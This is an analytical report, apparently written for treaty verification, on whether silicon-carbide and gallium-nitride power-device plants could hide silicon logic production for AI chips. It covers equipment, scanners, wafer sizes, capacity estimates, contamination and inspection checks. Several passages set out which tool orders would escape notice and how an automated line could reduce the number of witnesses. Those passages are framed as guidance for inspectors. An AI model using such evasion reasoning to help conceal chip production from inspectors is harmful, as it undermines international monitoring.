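By 2014 the company was developing what Wilson called "hybrid" production, which let it switch capacity back and forth between CMOS and SiC. The line could process up to 30,000 silicon wafers a month, and Compound Semiconductor's *X-FAB creates momentum for 6-inch SiC production* puts the SiC capacity ready for use at 5,000. The shared line was not secret, but it shows that a commercial plant can run both materials through many of the same machines at scale and still sell silicon chips to carmakers, whose standards are strict.

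The experiment added SiC to a silicon plant, however, while a hidden logic line would add silicon logic to an SiC plant. Lubbock already had every tool that CMOS requires. A plant built only for SiC would lack several, even for late-1990s logic with transistors 250 nm long. That logic has four or five layers of wiring, compared with one or two in an SiC switch, so the plant would need machines that polish patterned wafers flat between layers and tungsten deposition tools for the plugs that join them. It would also need implanters that can place boron and arsenic very near the surface, and furnaces that can grow an even oxide about 5 nm thick, a tenth the thickness of an SiC gate oxide. Used 200 mm versions of all these tools are plentiful, but an SiC maker has little need for tungsten plugs, so inspectors who see an order for tungsten deposition tools should ask about their purpose.

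Inspectors can also tell SiC wafers from silicon wafers by eye until metal covers the front, because bare SiC lets light through and silicon does not. A few silicon wafers do not prove that a plant makes silicon chips, because SiC plants use them to test machines cheaply. Boxes of silicon wafers with fine patterns on them would be stronger evidence.

X-FAB still earns most of its revenue from silicon. Its wide-bandgap revenue was $10.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 5 per cent of the group's total, according to Compound Semiconductor's *X-FAB announces Q2 results* (2026). Lubbock is therefore better described as a silicon fab that also makes SiC, and an inspectorate that listed it as a SiC plant would misjudge what it can do.

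### A research line in Germany

Fraunhofer IISB, a German research institute, has a smaller version of the same arrangement. It built its prototype line around a 0.8 µm silicon CMOS process, a generation from about 1990. The line takes 150 and 200 mm silicon wafers as standard, and also takes 150 mm SiC wafers.

The institute lists more extra SiC equipment than X-FAB did, covering epitaxy, trench etching, oxide growth, hot implantation, activation annealing and the heating of contacts. Some of those jobs could run on modified silicon machines, so the longer list may reflect a research line's freedom to dedicate a tool to each material. The institute also says it uses advanced contamination control to keep the line flexible.

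Fraunhofer IISB also makes logic circuits out of SiC itself. Its 2 µm SiC CMOS process offers both n-type and p-type transistors, with two layers of platinum wiring, for electronics that must work above 300 °C. A hidden logic line in an SiC plant would still have to use silicon, because logic made in SiC would take up far too much wafer area. Intel's 80286 processor of 1982, a silicon chip with finer 1.5 µm features, had 134,000 transistors on roughly 48 mm². At that density, an Nvidia H100's 80 billion transistors would fill about 1,600 SiC wafers of 150 mm, even if every chip worked. The low channel mobility of SiC would also make each transistor slow.

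### From 150 to 200 mm

Wolfspeed, the American company that long led the SiC wafer market, was the first to move to 200 mm wafers. It announced a 200 mm factory in May 2019, began construction that September and started production around the turn of 2022. These dates come from *E-car Slump Slows Migration to 200 mm SiC Production* (2025), published by the power-electronics trade fair PCIM.

According to PCIM's account, Wolfspeed's employees found ion implantation the critical problem in moving to 200 mm wafers, because the accelerators are much larger. The holders that carry wafers through the process shrank more than the company had expected, and epitaxy was also difficult. A 200 mm wafer has 1.78 times the area of a 150 mm wafer, but Poshun Chiu, an analyst at Yole, expected it to yield about 1.3 times as many good chips in 2025, because the 150 mm lines had had years to mature.

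Other makers delayed moving to 200 mm wafers while sales of electric cars outside China were weak. By Chiu's count, only Wolfspeed and Infineon were producing SiC devices on 200 mm wafers in May 2025. Many more have moved since. The table draws mainly on *Wafer Capacity Set to Surge* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, and includes later news where there is any.

| Plant | Wafer | Status |
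|---|---|---|
| Wolfspeed, Durham, North Carolina | 150 mm | closed, a month ahead of schedule, by early 2026 |
| Wolfspeed, Mohawk Valley, New York | 200 mm | in production, much of it idle |
| Infineon, Villach, Austria | 200 mm | shipping products since early 2025 |
| Infineon, Kulim, Malaysia | 200 mm | increasing output in March 2026 |
| STMicroelectronics, Catania, Italy | 200 mm | due to start production in 2026 |
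| STMicroelectronics and San'an, Chongqing, China | 200 mm | trial production in March 2026; planned capacity 480,000 wafers a year |
| CRRC Times Electric, Zhuzhou, China | 200 mm | line qualified by the end of 2025 |
| Mitsubishi Electric, Kikuchi, Japan | 200 mm | building complete; full production planned for 2027 |
| DB HiTek, South Korea | 200 mm | process qualified in September 2026; volume production planned for 2027 |

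The Infineon plant and ams OSRAM's microLED factory are both in Kulim, so inspectors there would have two large 200 mm plants to consider, neither listed as a logic fab. Infineon is still converting to 200 mm, and in October 2026 it changed a long-standing wafer contract with Wolfspeed from 150 to 200 mm, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Infineon signs 200mm SiC wafer agreement with Wolfspeed*. STMicroelectronics has since earmarked €5.1 billion for its Catania site and plans to hire about 2,300 people there, according to Compound Semiconductor's *STMicro to invest €5.1b Catania SiC fab*. The figures come from an agreement that workers have yet to approve.

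Among Chinese makers, San'an and CRRC Times Electric went to 200 mm SiC wafers. Silan Microelectronics instead combines 150 mm SiC with 300 mm silicon, which it says lowers its production costs. If Silan's two lines shared a site, the 300 mm silicon line would matter far more to an inspector than the SiC line.

These plants can be large. The venture in Chongqing is to process 40,000 wafers a month, more than the 33,000 of Fab 25, the Texas logic fab that SkyWater bought from Infineon. They can also run far below capacity for ordinary commercial reasons. Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy in 2025, blaming weak demand and Chinese competition, according to Electronics360's *Despite turmoil, the SiC sector pushes forward* (2025). It now says that its Mohawk Valley plant must reach 25 to 30 per cent of capacity for the company's gross margin to break even. That margin was minus 12.8 per cent in the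 quarter to September 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed’s revenue rebounds by 3.6% in September quarter to $155m*. The plant was therefore probably running at under a quarter of capacity more than four years after it opened.

A line shared with covert logic production needs spare machine time. An inspector can't treat spare time as suspicious, because the best-known plant in the industry has a lot of it. The inspector can instead compare wafer purchases with gas and power use, as at a laser plant. A company that grows its own SiC crystal, as Wolfspeed does, would also have to show its crystal output.

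### Does 200 mm make an SiC plant more like a logic fab?

The move to 200 mm wafers would help a SiC plant produce silicon logic, mainly because of the used-tool market. Logic fabs ran mainly on 200 mm wafers through the 1990s and on 300 mm from the following decade, so second-hand 200 mm equipment exists for every step of logic manufacturing down to about 90 nm. 150 mm equipment mostly stops several generations earlier. A 150 mm SiC plant would therefore struggle to find the machines for 130 nm logic, while a 200 mm plant could buy them from dealers or inherit them from an earlier silicon fab. Bosch makes SiC transistors in a former silicon fab in Roseville, California, and *Bosch boosts SiC capacity* (Compound Semiconductor, 2026) quotes an engineer who knows the site on how much its 200 mm tools help, given the long wait for new ones.

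Once a plant's robots, cassettes and loading ports take 200 mm wafers and its sensors can detect SiC, it can also move silicon and SiC wafers along the same route without changing parts. X-FAB could do this with 150 mm wafers, but most 150 mm SiC plants were built for smaller volumes and more manual work.

The new plants are also much more automated. Mitsubishi's 42,000 m² building has a fully automated production system, and PCIM's article treats automation as the reliable advantage of 200 mm lines, even while their yields lag. Automation could help someone hide a logic line, because fewer operators handle the wafers and so fewer people could notice an odd batch and report it. But an automated plant's central computer system records which lot entered which machine and when. Inspectors could compare that log with the wafers bought and the chips sold, and a forger would also have to make it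 agree with the machines' own records.

Moving to larger wafers doesn't require finer lithography, because the feature sizes of an SiC switch depend on the voltage it must withstand and the current it must carry. At 0.5 to 1 µm, those features remain within easy reach of an i-line scanner. SiC makers seldom publish their scanner models, so an outsider has to infer the finest node a plant could print from its device features and its history. Under its previous owner, the Roseville plant typically made silicon devices at 0.25 µm. X-FAB as a group offers CMOS down to 0.13 µm, though not necessarily in Lubbock. A typical SiC plant could therefore print logic at about 250 nm. A plant with KrF scanners, which it might justify as preparation for narrower trenches, could reach 130 nm. A dry ArF scanner would be hard to justify, and without one the plant couldn't get near 65 nm, the finest node that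 200 mm logic fabs reach.

SiC plants also lack copper plating baths and copper polishing tools, because SiC switches carry their current through thick aluminium. The lack of copper would not by itself rule out older logic, since logic makers used aluminium until about the 180 nm generation. It would stop an SiC plant from making 90 nm logic on its declared tools, but the plant's scanners would also prevent that.

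At best, such a plant could make roughly 2,300 H100s' worth of 130 nm logic a month. The Chongqing venture's 40,000 wafers a month, at about ten masks each, need 400,000 exposures. A 130 nm logic wafer needs perhaps 25 masks, so the same scanners could pattern about 16,000 of those a month if the plant made no SiC. About seven such wafers would hold as many transistors as an H100. Over a year, the output would be at most 2 per cent of the number Nvidia shipped in 2024, and the chips would use even more electricity than 90 nm ones. The estimate assumes that all the scanners are KrF machines, which no SiC plant needs. With i-line scanners and a 220 nm process, the plant could make only a few hundred H100s' worth a month.

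Moving to 200 mm wafers would let an SiC plant that could make almost no useful logic make a small amount, poorly. The move adds more to the plant's value as cover for a separate silicon logic line. A customs officer would see nothing odd in a 200 mm implanter, oxidation furnace, polysilicon reactor or plasma etcher addressed to an SiC company, but should stop a 300 mm etcher or an immersion scanner, since neither fits any SiC product now made in volume.

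### Wafers of 300 mm

That last test will eventually stop working. SICC, a Chinese wafer maker, showed a 300 mm SiC wafer in Munich in November 2024 and planned to make small volumes from 2027. In January 2026 Wolfspeed (2026) announced its own single-crystal 300 mm wafer. The wafer had no devices on it, and the company described "a clear path to future volume commercialization" but gave no date. Wolfspeed does not seem to be in a hurry. It spent $11 million on equipment and buildings in the quarter to September, and its chief executive said that a planned $1.5 billion government loan was not for new sites or floor space.

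In November 2026 Infineon (2026) announced that it had made working power devices on 300 mm SiC wafers at Villach, using its existing silicon equipment. It expects 2.3 times as many chips from each wafer as at 200 mm. It will settle the timing of production with its customers and is continuing with its 200 mm plans in the meantime. Eighteen months earlier, Infineon had said at PCIM that commercial use of larger SiC wafers was still a long way off.

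The move to 200 mm gives a rough idea of how long 300 mm SiC might take. Wolfspeed, then part of Cree, showed its first 200 mm wafer in 2015, needed more than six years to reach production, and was joined by a second company only in 2025. At that pace, 300 mm SiC would enter production around 2031 and become common in the mid-2030s. Infineon's result could shorten the wait, since existing 300 mm silicon power fabs could add SiC gradually, as Lubbock did at 150 mm. Weak demand could just as easily lengthen it, because plants that can't fill their 200 mm lines have little reason to pay for larger ones.

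Once 300 mm SiC plants exist, wafer size will no longer distinguish them from advanced logic fabs. A company could then justify ordering 300 mm furnaces, etchers, implanters and handling robots for an SiC plant. The main order it couldn't explain would be an immersion scanner, along with copper and polishing equipment. A treaty annex that flagged 300 mm tools bound for power-device makers would work in 2027 but produce mostly false alarms ten years later, so it would be better to write the annex around scanners from the start.

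Silicon carbide (SiC) plants could eventually have a plausible reason to run copper lines. Wolfspeed is offering 300 mm SiC, which conducts heat well, as a base material for the packages that hold AI processors and their memory. PCIM reports that the company thinks the material could be used this way by the end of the decade. A plant that wired such packages would need copper plating, polishing and lines finer than a micrometre, on 300 mm wafers. However, the 2025 draft agreement counts equipment used to package AI chips as AI chip-making equipment, so a plant that gave this reason for its copper line would be declaring itself part of the monitored supply chain.

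## Gallium nitride on silicon

Makers of GaN power switches avoid most of the wait that SiC makers face while suppliers learn to grow larger crystals, because they buy silicon wafers and grow a few micrometres of GaN on top. Large GaN crystals are rare and expensive, and a GaN switch hardly needs one because its current runs sideways through a thin layer near the surface. The wafer underneath is mainly a support. The coated wafer has a standard silicon diameter, is as opaque as silicon and behaves much like silicon in most machines, so a plant can process it on silicon tools.

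Of the five families of compound semiconductor plant, GaN-on-silicon plants have the most in common with a logic fab. An inspector has to work out whether making GaN gives a plant a reason to own logic tools, or whether the plants that make it already had those tools.

### Growing GaN on silicon

GaN makers use the (111) face of silicon because its atoms form triangles, as GaN's do, but the two crystals still match poorly. Neighbouring atoms are 0.384 nm apart on that face and 0.319 nm apart in a layer of GaN, a difference of 17 per cent. Logic fabs use the (100) face. The two kinds of wafer look alike, but the supplier's invoice gives the orientation and an X-ray measurement confirms it in minutes. A GaN plant that buys more than test quantities of (100) wafers should be able to explain why.

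Manufacturers grow gallium nitride on silicon by MOCVD, as in an LED plant. The reactor first deposits a layer of aluminium nitride 0.1 to 0.2 µm thick, because gallium would attack bare silicon at growth temperature and leave pits.

Cooling causes the next problem. GaN shrinks by about three parts per million more than silicon for every degree, which adds up to about 0.3 per cent between 1,050 °C and room temperature. A GaN film on a 300 mm wafer would end up 0.9 mm narrower than the wafer if it could slide freely. Since it can't, it stays stretched and pulls the wafer into a shallow bowl. For small bends, the depth of the bowl is

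bow = 3 × stress × film thickness × diameter² / (4 × stiffness × wafer thickness²)

The stress is about 1 gigapascal (GPa), and the stiffness of a silicon (111) wafer in this formula is 229 GPa. A film 5 µm thick would bow a standard 200 mm wafer by 1.2 mm and a standard 300 mm wafer by 2.5 mm, although the film would crack before it grew that thick. Most production tools need a bow of no more than about 0.05 mm, so on a 300 mm wafer the grower has to cancel about 98 per cent of the stress.

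The grower offsets the tension that cooling creates by compressing the film during growth. Aluminium nitride has a slightly smaller atomic spacing than GaN, so GaN grown on it starts out compressed. Several layers of aluminium gallium nitride (AlGaN), each with less aluminium than the one below, keep the film compressed as it thickens. The wafer bends in the hot reactor and becomes nearly flat as it cools.

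Johannes Schoiswohl, who runs Infineon's GaN business, told Stevenson in *Power GaN*, an interview from late 2024, that larger wafers are harder and that beyond a certain film thickness "they simply crack". Higher voltages need thicker films, because the film has to insulate the switch from the silicon below. Schoiswohl saw a way to go from 100-volt to 650-volt devices on 300 mm wafers, but expected higher voltages to be more challenging and suggested thicker wafers as one solution. The formula supports this, since a 1 mm wafer would bow 40 per cent less than a standard 0.775 mm one.

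The reactor then grows the current-carrying GaN on top of these layers, followed by an AlGaN barrier about 20 nm thick. Both crystals are electrically polarised, the barrier more strongly, and the difference draws a dense sheet of electrons to the boundary between them without any dopant. The result is a high-electron-mobility transistor like the GaAs ones in radio chips.

The electron sheet also makes the transistor conduct when its gate has no voltage. This is dangerous in a power supply because a failed control circuit would leave the switch on. Many makers therefore add a final layer of p-type GaN, about 80 nm thick, which empties the channel beneath it. A switch that is off by default is called enhancement-mode, or e-mode, and one that is on by default is called depletion-mode, or d-mode.

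### From coated wafer to power switch

The plant first etches away the p-type GaN except in narrow stripes where the gates will be. The etch has to stop on the 20 nm barrier, because removing even a few nanometres of it would lower the density of the electron sheet. Engineers use a chlorine plasma with an added gas that slows the etch sharply when it reaches the aluminium in the barrier.

An implanter then fires ions, often nitrogen, into the gaps between transistors to damage the crystal so that it stops conducting. Because the damage is intended, the plant skips the very hot anneal that a logic fab would use after an implant. The plant then adds a coat of silicon nitride and metal contacts for the source and drain. Plants that share silicon tools avoid gold, so their contacts are usually based on titanium and aluminium. Heating the contacts to 500 or 600 °C makes them conduct well.

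The plant adds metal plates that sit on a layer of insulator and extend past the gate. These spread out the electric field, which would otherwise peak at the gate's edge and break the device down. A few layers of thick metal carry the current, and a grinder thins the wafer at the end.

| | GaN power switch on silicon | 28 nm logic |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafer | (111) face, sometimes extra thick | (100) face, standard thickness |
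| Source of electrons | polarisation of the crystal | implanted dopants |
| p-type transistors | none in ordinary processes | about half of all transistors |
| Gate length | about 0.2 to 1 µm | about 30 nm |
| Hottest step after epitaxy | about 800 °C | around 1,000 °C |
| Wiring | a few thick layers | about ten layers, mostly fine copper |

The MOCVD reactors are the only major machines in this process that are not useful on a logic line. Many of the others, including the etchers, implanters, deposition chambers, wet benches and scanners, are silicon machines with different settings.

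A plant that makes only GaN switches does not need several of the steps used to make silicon logic, including silicon epitaxy, the growth of thin gate oxides in furnaces, and anneals that last about a second at 1,000 °C. It also has little reason to etch trenches in silicon, fill them with oxide and polish them flat, which is how a logic fab separates its transistors. An oxidation furnace would be less out of place in an SiC plant, which grows gate oxide itself. How much of a logic line a GaN plant could run therefore depends largely on whether it also makes silicon devices.

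### Innoscience's scanners

Innoscience, a Chinese company founded in December 2015, makes GaN power devices and was the first to mass-produce them on 200 mm silicon wafers. In January 2021 it agreed to buy several XT:400 i-line and XT:860 KrF scanners from ASML, which would adapt them for GaN wafers, according to *Innoscience and ASML signed collaboration agreement* (2021) on the Chinese chip-industry news site Ijiwei. *Innoscience Introduces ASML Lithography Scanners in GaN on Si Manufacturing* (everything PE, 2021) reports that equipment arrived in the second quarter, reached trial production within three months and entered mass production in October. This was the first time a maker of GaN power devices on 200 mm silicon had used an ASML scanner in mass production.

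ASML's current versions of these machines print down to 220 nm and 110 nm. LeadLeo (2026), a Chinese research firm, gives 130 nm as the finest logic node that KrF serves. The machines Innoscience bought are therefore suited to 130 nm logic at best, a generation from about 2001. GaN switches don't need anything finer, and most don't need the KrF machine's full resolution.

Neither company appears to have announced a finer machine for Innoscience since then, but this is weak evidence that it has none, because chip makers seldom publish lists of their tools. At the time of the deal in 2021, an ASML marketing director said the 200 mm range, which includes dry ArF, suited GaN because imaging and overlay needs "will evolve over time". An order for a dry ArF scanner would therefore fit ASML's stated expectations for this market, but an order for an immersion scanner would not. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*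 describes one immersion scanner as a tool for 300 mm wafers at advanced nodes.

Innoscience's accounts offer another check. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong at the end of 2024, which gave it money for expansion, according to Yao (2026), *China's GaN challengers are no longer playing catch-up*. An immersion scanner costs roughly €75 million, and Innoscience's 2024 revenue was only a little over €100 million, so the purchase would be hard to hide in its published accounts. It would not appear there if another company owned the machine.

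The plant is also too small to matter much as a shared line. Innoscience could process about 13,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. At 15 masks each, that takes 195,000 exposures a month, which one XT:400L could make in slightly more than a month at ASML's rated speed of 250 wafers an hour. In practice, a plant would need three or four scanners.

If all of them were KrF machines and Innoscience stopped making GaN, the same exposures would pattern about 7,800 wafers of 130 nm logic, with as many transistors as about 1,150 H100s. A year's output would come to less than 1 per cent of the H100-class chips that Nvidia shipped in 2024, and the plant would first need the silicon tools that GaN production doesn't require.

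TechInsights' *Innoscience at a Strategic Crossroad* (2025) reports that Innoscience was expanding quickly while still making significant losses, and needed to fill more of its capacity. Idle machines there have an ordinary commercial explanation, as they do at Wolfspeed's half-empty SiC plant.

### Infineon at Villach

In September 2024, Infineon (2024) announced the first 300 mm GaN power wafers, made on a pilot line within the existing 300 mm silicon production at its power-device fab in Villach, Austria. Infineon said the process could use existing 300 mm silicon equipment because GaN and silicon are "very similar in manufacturing processes".

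Stevenson reports that Infineon grew the GaN layers on dedicated MOCVD tools and then processed the wafers on standard silicon lines. Infineon took 18 months to develop the process from its 200 mm version. Schoiswohl said the results were better than expected because 300 mm tools perform better than 200 mm ones and allow closer monitoring and control.

Little has been published about how Infineon kept gallium away from its silicon transistors. According to Stevenson, Infineon took care to keep the GaN wafers from contaminating the 300 mm line. Neither the interview nor Infineon's announcement explains how the company checked for contamination, what limits it set or which machines it kept separate.

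Villach is therefore good evidence that a company with valuable silicon products will run GaN wafers on the same line, but much weaker evidence that the line would be clean enough for advanced logic. Villach makes power devices, whose gate oxides are usually tens of nanometres thick, whereas the gate insulator in a 28 nm logic transistor is about 2 nm thick.

Volume production has taken longer than Infineon first planned. In late 2024 the company expected to ship engineering samples by the end of 2025 and increase production in 2026. *Infineon* (2025), a notice from the German industry association Silicon Saxony, described the programme as still on schedule in July 2025, with samples due in the fourth quarter. In October 2026, production was due to start at the end of 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *Infineon establishing first high-volume fab for GaN power semiconductors on 300mm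 wafers*. Infineon will invest about €1.1 billion at Villach by 2034, and the European Commission has approved €319 million in Austrian state aid for the project.

Infineon will spend that money in existing cleanrooms, so satellite images, which several treaty proposals rely on to find new chip plants, would probably show very little of one of the largest investments ever made in Austria's high-tech industry. The subsidy partly makes up for this by creating a public record, which an unsubsidised conversion might not leave. The Brussels Times' *EU greenlights €319m Austrian aid for trailblazing semiconductor upgrade* (2026) reports that the Commission will publish a non-confidential version of its decision, and that Villach already makes GaN devices on 200 mm wafers.

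Wafer size may stop being a warning sign sooner for GaN plants than for SiC plants. SiC devices on 300 mm wafers may not enter production until around 2031, but GaN devices should do so about three years earlier. From then on, a GaN company could order 300 mm etchers, implanters and handling robots and point to Villach as a precedent. Stevenson reports that Infineon may eventually devote a whole 300 mm line to GaN, and that its 300 mm equipment in Dresden could also make GaN devices.

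The scanners in a 300 mm power fab would still limit how fine a node it could reach. With KrF scanners and a 130 nm process, the fab would need about three wafers to match the transistor count of one H100, the same number that a 200 mm fab would need at 90 nm. The larger wafers would make up for about one generation of older lithography.

### Intel's digital circuits on GaN

Intel has brought GaN closer to logic than any power-device maker has. An AI chip runs at under a volt and draws hundreds of amperes, and currents that large waste power in every millimetre of wiring. Intel therefore wants to convert the voltage on a small GaN chip, or chiplet, in the same package as the processor. The converter needs control circuits, and the most efficient kind is CMOS, which requires p-type transistors that ordinary GaN processes can't make. To provide them, Intel put silicon p-type transistors on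 the GaN wafer.

The method is easiest to follow in an earlier version called DrGaN, which Han Wui Then (2024) described for Intel in *Combining a CMOS driver and a GaN power switch*. The team bonds a donor silicon wafer onto a 300 mm silicon wafer that already has its GaN layers. The donor splits along a plane the team weakened beforehand, leaving a thin film of silicon. The team implants dopants in this film and anneals it to make the silicon transistors. It deposits the gate insulator of the GaN transistors only after this anneal, because high temperatures would damage the insulator, and it keeps all later steps cool. A single set of copper wiring connects both kinds of transistor.

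An earlier process built the silicon transistors last, which exposed the GaN gate insulator to the heat of the silicon anneals and required extra masks to connect the two levels.

DrGaN's GaN transistors had channels as short as 30 nm, but its silicon transistors had 180 nm channels, about the size of those in processors from 2000. The demonstration chip was a power switch and its driver, in which a silicon transistor and a GaN transistor form an inverter, the simplest CMOS circuit. Then's figures for transistor width imply 1,376 identical cells. The cells work in parallel, so the chip amounts to one large inverter that turns one large switch on and off.

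Intel took the next step at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) in December 2025. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breakthrough Thin GaN Chiplet Technology*, written by members of the Intel team, reports a chiplet made on a 300 mm wafer and ground until only 19 µm of silicon remained beneath the devices. Its GaN transistors had gates as short as 30 nm and blocked up to 78 volts. The team also built a library of digital circuits, each combining n-type GaN transistors with p-type silicon ones:

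- inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse
- NAND gates, which output a 0 only when both inputs are 1
- multiplexers, which select one of several inputs
- flip-flops, which store one bit
- ring oscillators, loops of inverters that engineers use to measure speed

All of them worked, and each inverter switched in 33 picoseconds, with consistent results across the wafer. PCIM's *300 mm GaN chiplets for high power density* (2026) reports that the GaN transistors should last ten years at up to 1.84 volts and 90 °C, with one failure in a million.

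Size, speed and power are better measures than transistor count of how far this technology is from AI chips. A flip-flop has roughly two dozen transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, but a designer can in principle build any processor from inverters, NAND gates and flip-flops.

If the new silicon transistors are as large as DrGaN's, Nvidia's GeForce2 GTS of 2000, a 180 nm chip with 25 million transistors on 88 mm², is a reasonable guide to their density. At that density, the transistors in one H100 would cover four 300 mm wafers, even if every circuit worked. A signal commonly passes through 20 or more gates in one clock cycle. At 33 picoseconds per gate, that would limit the clock to about 1.5 GHz, and gates in a real chip would be slower because they drive longer wires. DrGaN's driver also ran at 1.8 volts, against about 0.75 volts for a modern AI chip, and that difference alone would make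 each switching event use nearly six times as much energy.

This technology would be a poor choice for making AI chips in secret, but a company could use it to justify ordering equipment that an ordinary GaN plant can't easily explain. A 300 mm plant that copied Intel's process would have good reason to own dopant implanters, high-temperature anneal tools, advanced gate insulator tools and copper wiring lines. It would also have a reason to buy silicon wafers suitable for logic, because the process needs donor wafers. It should need at most one donor for each GaN wafer, and it could polish and reuse the donors, so an inspector could still compare purchases of the two.

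### Does any GaN maker need immersion lithography?

A finer scanner would bring almost no benefit for most GaN switches. A switch needs a gap between gate and drain wide enough to hold back the voltage. According to Then, gaps of 0.2 to 1 µm gave breakdown voltages of up to about 60 volts. At the same rate, a 650-volt switch would need a gap of at least 11 µm, and commercial designs allow more for safety. Each transistor in such a device is perhaps 20 µm wide, so shortening its gate from 0.5 µm to 0.05 µm would save little more than 2 per cent of the area.

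Shorter gates help more at low voltages. In DrGaN the gap was only 0.4 µm, so the 0.18 µm gate took up a substantial part of the transistor. Shorter gates also need less charge to switch, and Intel measured its best performance at 30 nm. Demand for GaN converters beside AI processors could therefore push some makers from KrF to dry ArF scanners.

Even 30 nm gates don't necessarily require immersion lithography. A lone gate is much easier to print than the dense lines of a logic chip, and a fab can print a wider slot and then narrow it by coating its sides. An electron-beam writer could also draw the gates, though probably too slowly for mass production. The lithography tools Intel used aren't named in the accounts of its work. Intel already owns many immersion scanners for its processors, so it doesn't need GaN to justify them.

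GaN power makers without a logic business do not appear to need immersion scanners, and one that ordered such a scanner would have to justify it by the need to print short gates. Inspectors could check that claim by examining the photomasks, as at a photonics plant, because a GaN chiplet needs very fine printing only for its gates and perhaps a layer or two around them. Silicon transistors 180 nm long do not justify an immersion scanner, since a KrF scanner can print them.

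An inspector can ask a photonics company why it does not buy its silicon chips from a foundry. The question is less useful for a GaN company, which could give the same good technical reason as Intel for making its own silicon transistors. When the driver is on a separate chip from the GaN switch, the connection between them makes the voltage overshoot and ring, which limits how fast the switch can run.

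### A close match to silicon fabs, or silicon fabs already?

The process steps strongly suggest that GaN-on-silicon is the best cover in any of the five families. The wafers are silicon, they already come in 200 mm and will soon be in production at 300 mm, and Infineon has processed them on a working silicon line. Only the MOCVD reactors would look out of place in a logic fab.

The list of companies points the other way. Most of them make GaN in fabs that already made silicon chips.

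| Company | What the site or company made before GaN | GaN wafer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon, Villach | silicon power devices | 200 mm, moving to 300 mm | 300 mm production due by the end of 2027 |
| Polar Semiconductor, Minnesota | silicon power devices and sensors | 200 mm | new licence for a GaN process |
| X-FAB | silicon chips for other companies | 200 mm | open to outside customers |
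| Intel | processors | 300 mm | research |
| Innoscience | nothing, as the company began with GaN | 200 mm | mass production |

*Polar and Imec announce 8-inch GaN partnership* (Compound Semiconductor, 2026) reports that the US foundry Polar will license imec's complete GaN process, from epitaxy to device, and make e-mode switches for 40 to 650 volts at its plant in Bloomington. X-FAB offers a d-mode GaN process to outside customers, according to Semiconductor Today (2025). TSMC, which is leaving the GaN business, also made GaN devices alongside silicon.

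For plants like these, GaN adds very little to the cover. Silicon power products already account for a fab's oxidation furnaces, implanters and anneals, and GaN work would add only MOCVD reactors, ammonia and a contamination risk to any logic line. An inspector's concern about what Villach could make should rest on its 300 mm silicon line, and would be nearly the same if Infineon had never grown any GaN.

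That argument assumes that the inspector's register includes silicon power fabs, which is not certain. The 2025 draft agreement focuses on advanced chips and sets its threshold at 28 nm, so a fab that makes only power devices might not appear on a register of logic plants, whatever its wafer size. Leaving out "GaN plants" would be harmless only if the register listed every 300 mm silicon fab, including those that make power devices.

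Innoscience is the clearest exception, because its plants make GaN devices and would not appear on a list of silicon fabs. They should rank somewhat above LED plants for inspection, since they have KrF scanners and routinely process 200 mm silicon wafers. But they lack much of the equipment for making silicon transistors, and their known scanners have a resolution limit of about 130 nm. A dedicated GaN plant with 300 mm tools, an immersion scanner and a silicon transistor process would be a much stronger candidate for hiding logic production, but no company is known to have built one.

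## Cleanliness: dust, metals and keeping materials apart

Infineon runs GaN wafers through a working silicon line at Villach but has said little about how it keeps gallium off its silicon chips. Premise 3, that hidden logic wafers would stay clean enough to work, depends on such details. In a chip plant, "clean" can mean free of airborne dust, which ruins patterns, or free of stray metal atoms on the wafer, which change how silicon conducts. A plant can control dust well and metals poorly, or the reverse.

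### Dust and the ISO classes

The international standard ISO 14644-1 sorts cleanrooms into nine classes by the number of particles in a cubic metre of air. The limit for class N is

particles per m³ = 10^N × (0.1 / size)^2.08

where "size" is the smallest particle that counts, in micrometres. Each class therefore allows ten times as much dust as the one below it. The limits in the table come from Beckman Coulter's *ISO 14644 cleanroom recovery testing explained*, a guide from a maker of particle counters. The last column gives typical practice, and individual plants can differ from it by a class or so.

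| ISO class | Old US class | Particles over 0.1 µm per m³ | Particles over 0.5 µm per m³ | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 35 | air around the wafer in a modern logic fab, often cleaner still |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 352 | older logic fabs that carry wafers in the open |
| 5 | 100 | 100,000 | 3,520 | SiC and GaN power plants; lithography in LED plants |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 | rooms of modern logic fabs; chip processing in LED plants |
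| 7 | 10,000 | no limit set | 352,000 | crystal growth and grinding in LED plants |

A particle ruins a chip when it is wide enough to break a line or bridge two of them. By the usual rule of thumb, that size is half the width of the narrowest pattern. Most particles below 250 nm are therefore harmless to a SiC switch with 0.5 µm features. The finest wires in 28 nm logic are about 45 nm wide, so particles as small as about 22 nm can do damage. For the most sensitive parts of today's leading chips, the figure is as low as 3 nm, according to IRDS's *Yield Enhancement* (2024), a chapter of the engineering association IEEE's technology roadmap.

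Small particles also outnumber large ones, with numbers rising roughly with the inverse square of size, so the same air holds about 130 times as many particles above 22 nm as above 250 nm. The ISO class doesn't reflect this difference, because the standard only covers size thresholds from 0.1 to 5 µm. The class can't describe what the particles are made of either, as ANSI, the US standards body, notes in its summary, so a fleck of gold counts the same as a flake of skin.

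### Why the room matters less than it did

Logic fabs once kept the whole room clean enough for bare wafers. With 300 mm wafers they moved to sealed boxes called FOUPs (front-opening unified pods), which usually hold 25 wafers. The box docks with a tool, and a robot lifts the wafers into a small enclosure with its own filtered air. People, who shed a lot of dust, stay outside the enclosure. Many 200 mm plants use a similar box that opens at the bottom.

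The IRDS no longer sets limits for airborne chemicals in the cleanroom as a whole, because the right level depends on how each plant layers its protection. It concentrates on the air next to the wafer, where tolerances can be extremely tight. The limit for the most critical steps is 10¹⁰ oxygen atoms on each square centimetre of bare silicon, and in the IRDS model, ozone at 1,000 parts per trillion leaves that many in 5 to 50 seconds. Fabs therefore flush the boxes that hold the wafers with clean gas.

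An inspector can learn little from a room's cleanliness class, because an LED hall at ISO 7 could contain a row of enclosed tools whose wafers never touch the hall's air, and an ISO 5 room is ordinary in a power-device plant. The boxes that carry wafers between tools are better evidence. A plant that works on 150 mm sapphire or 100 mm InP has no use for 300 mm boxes (FOUPs), though a GaN power plant moving to 300 mm wafers will need them.

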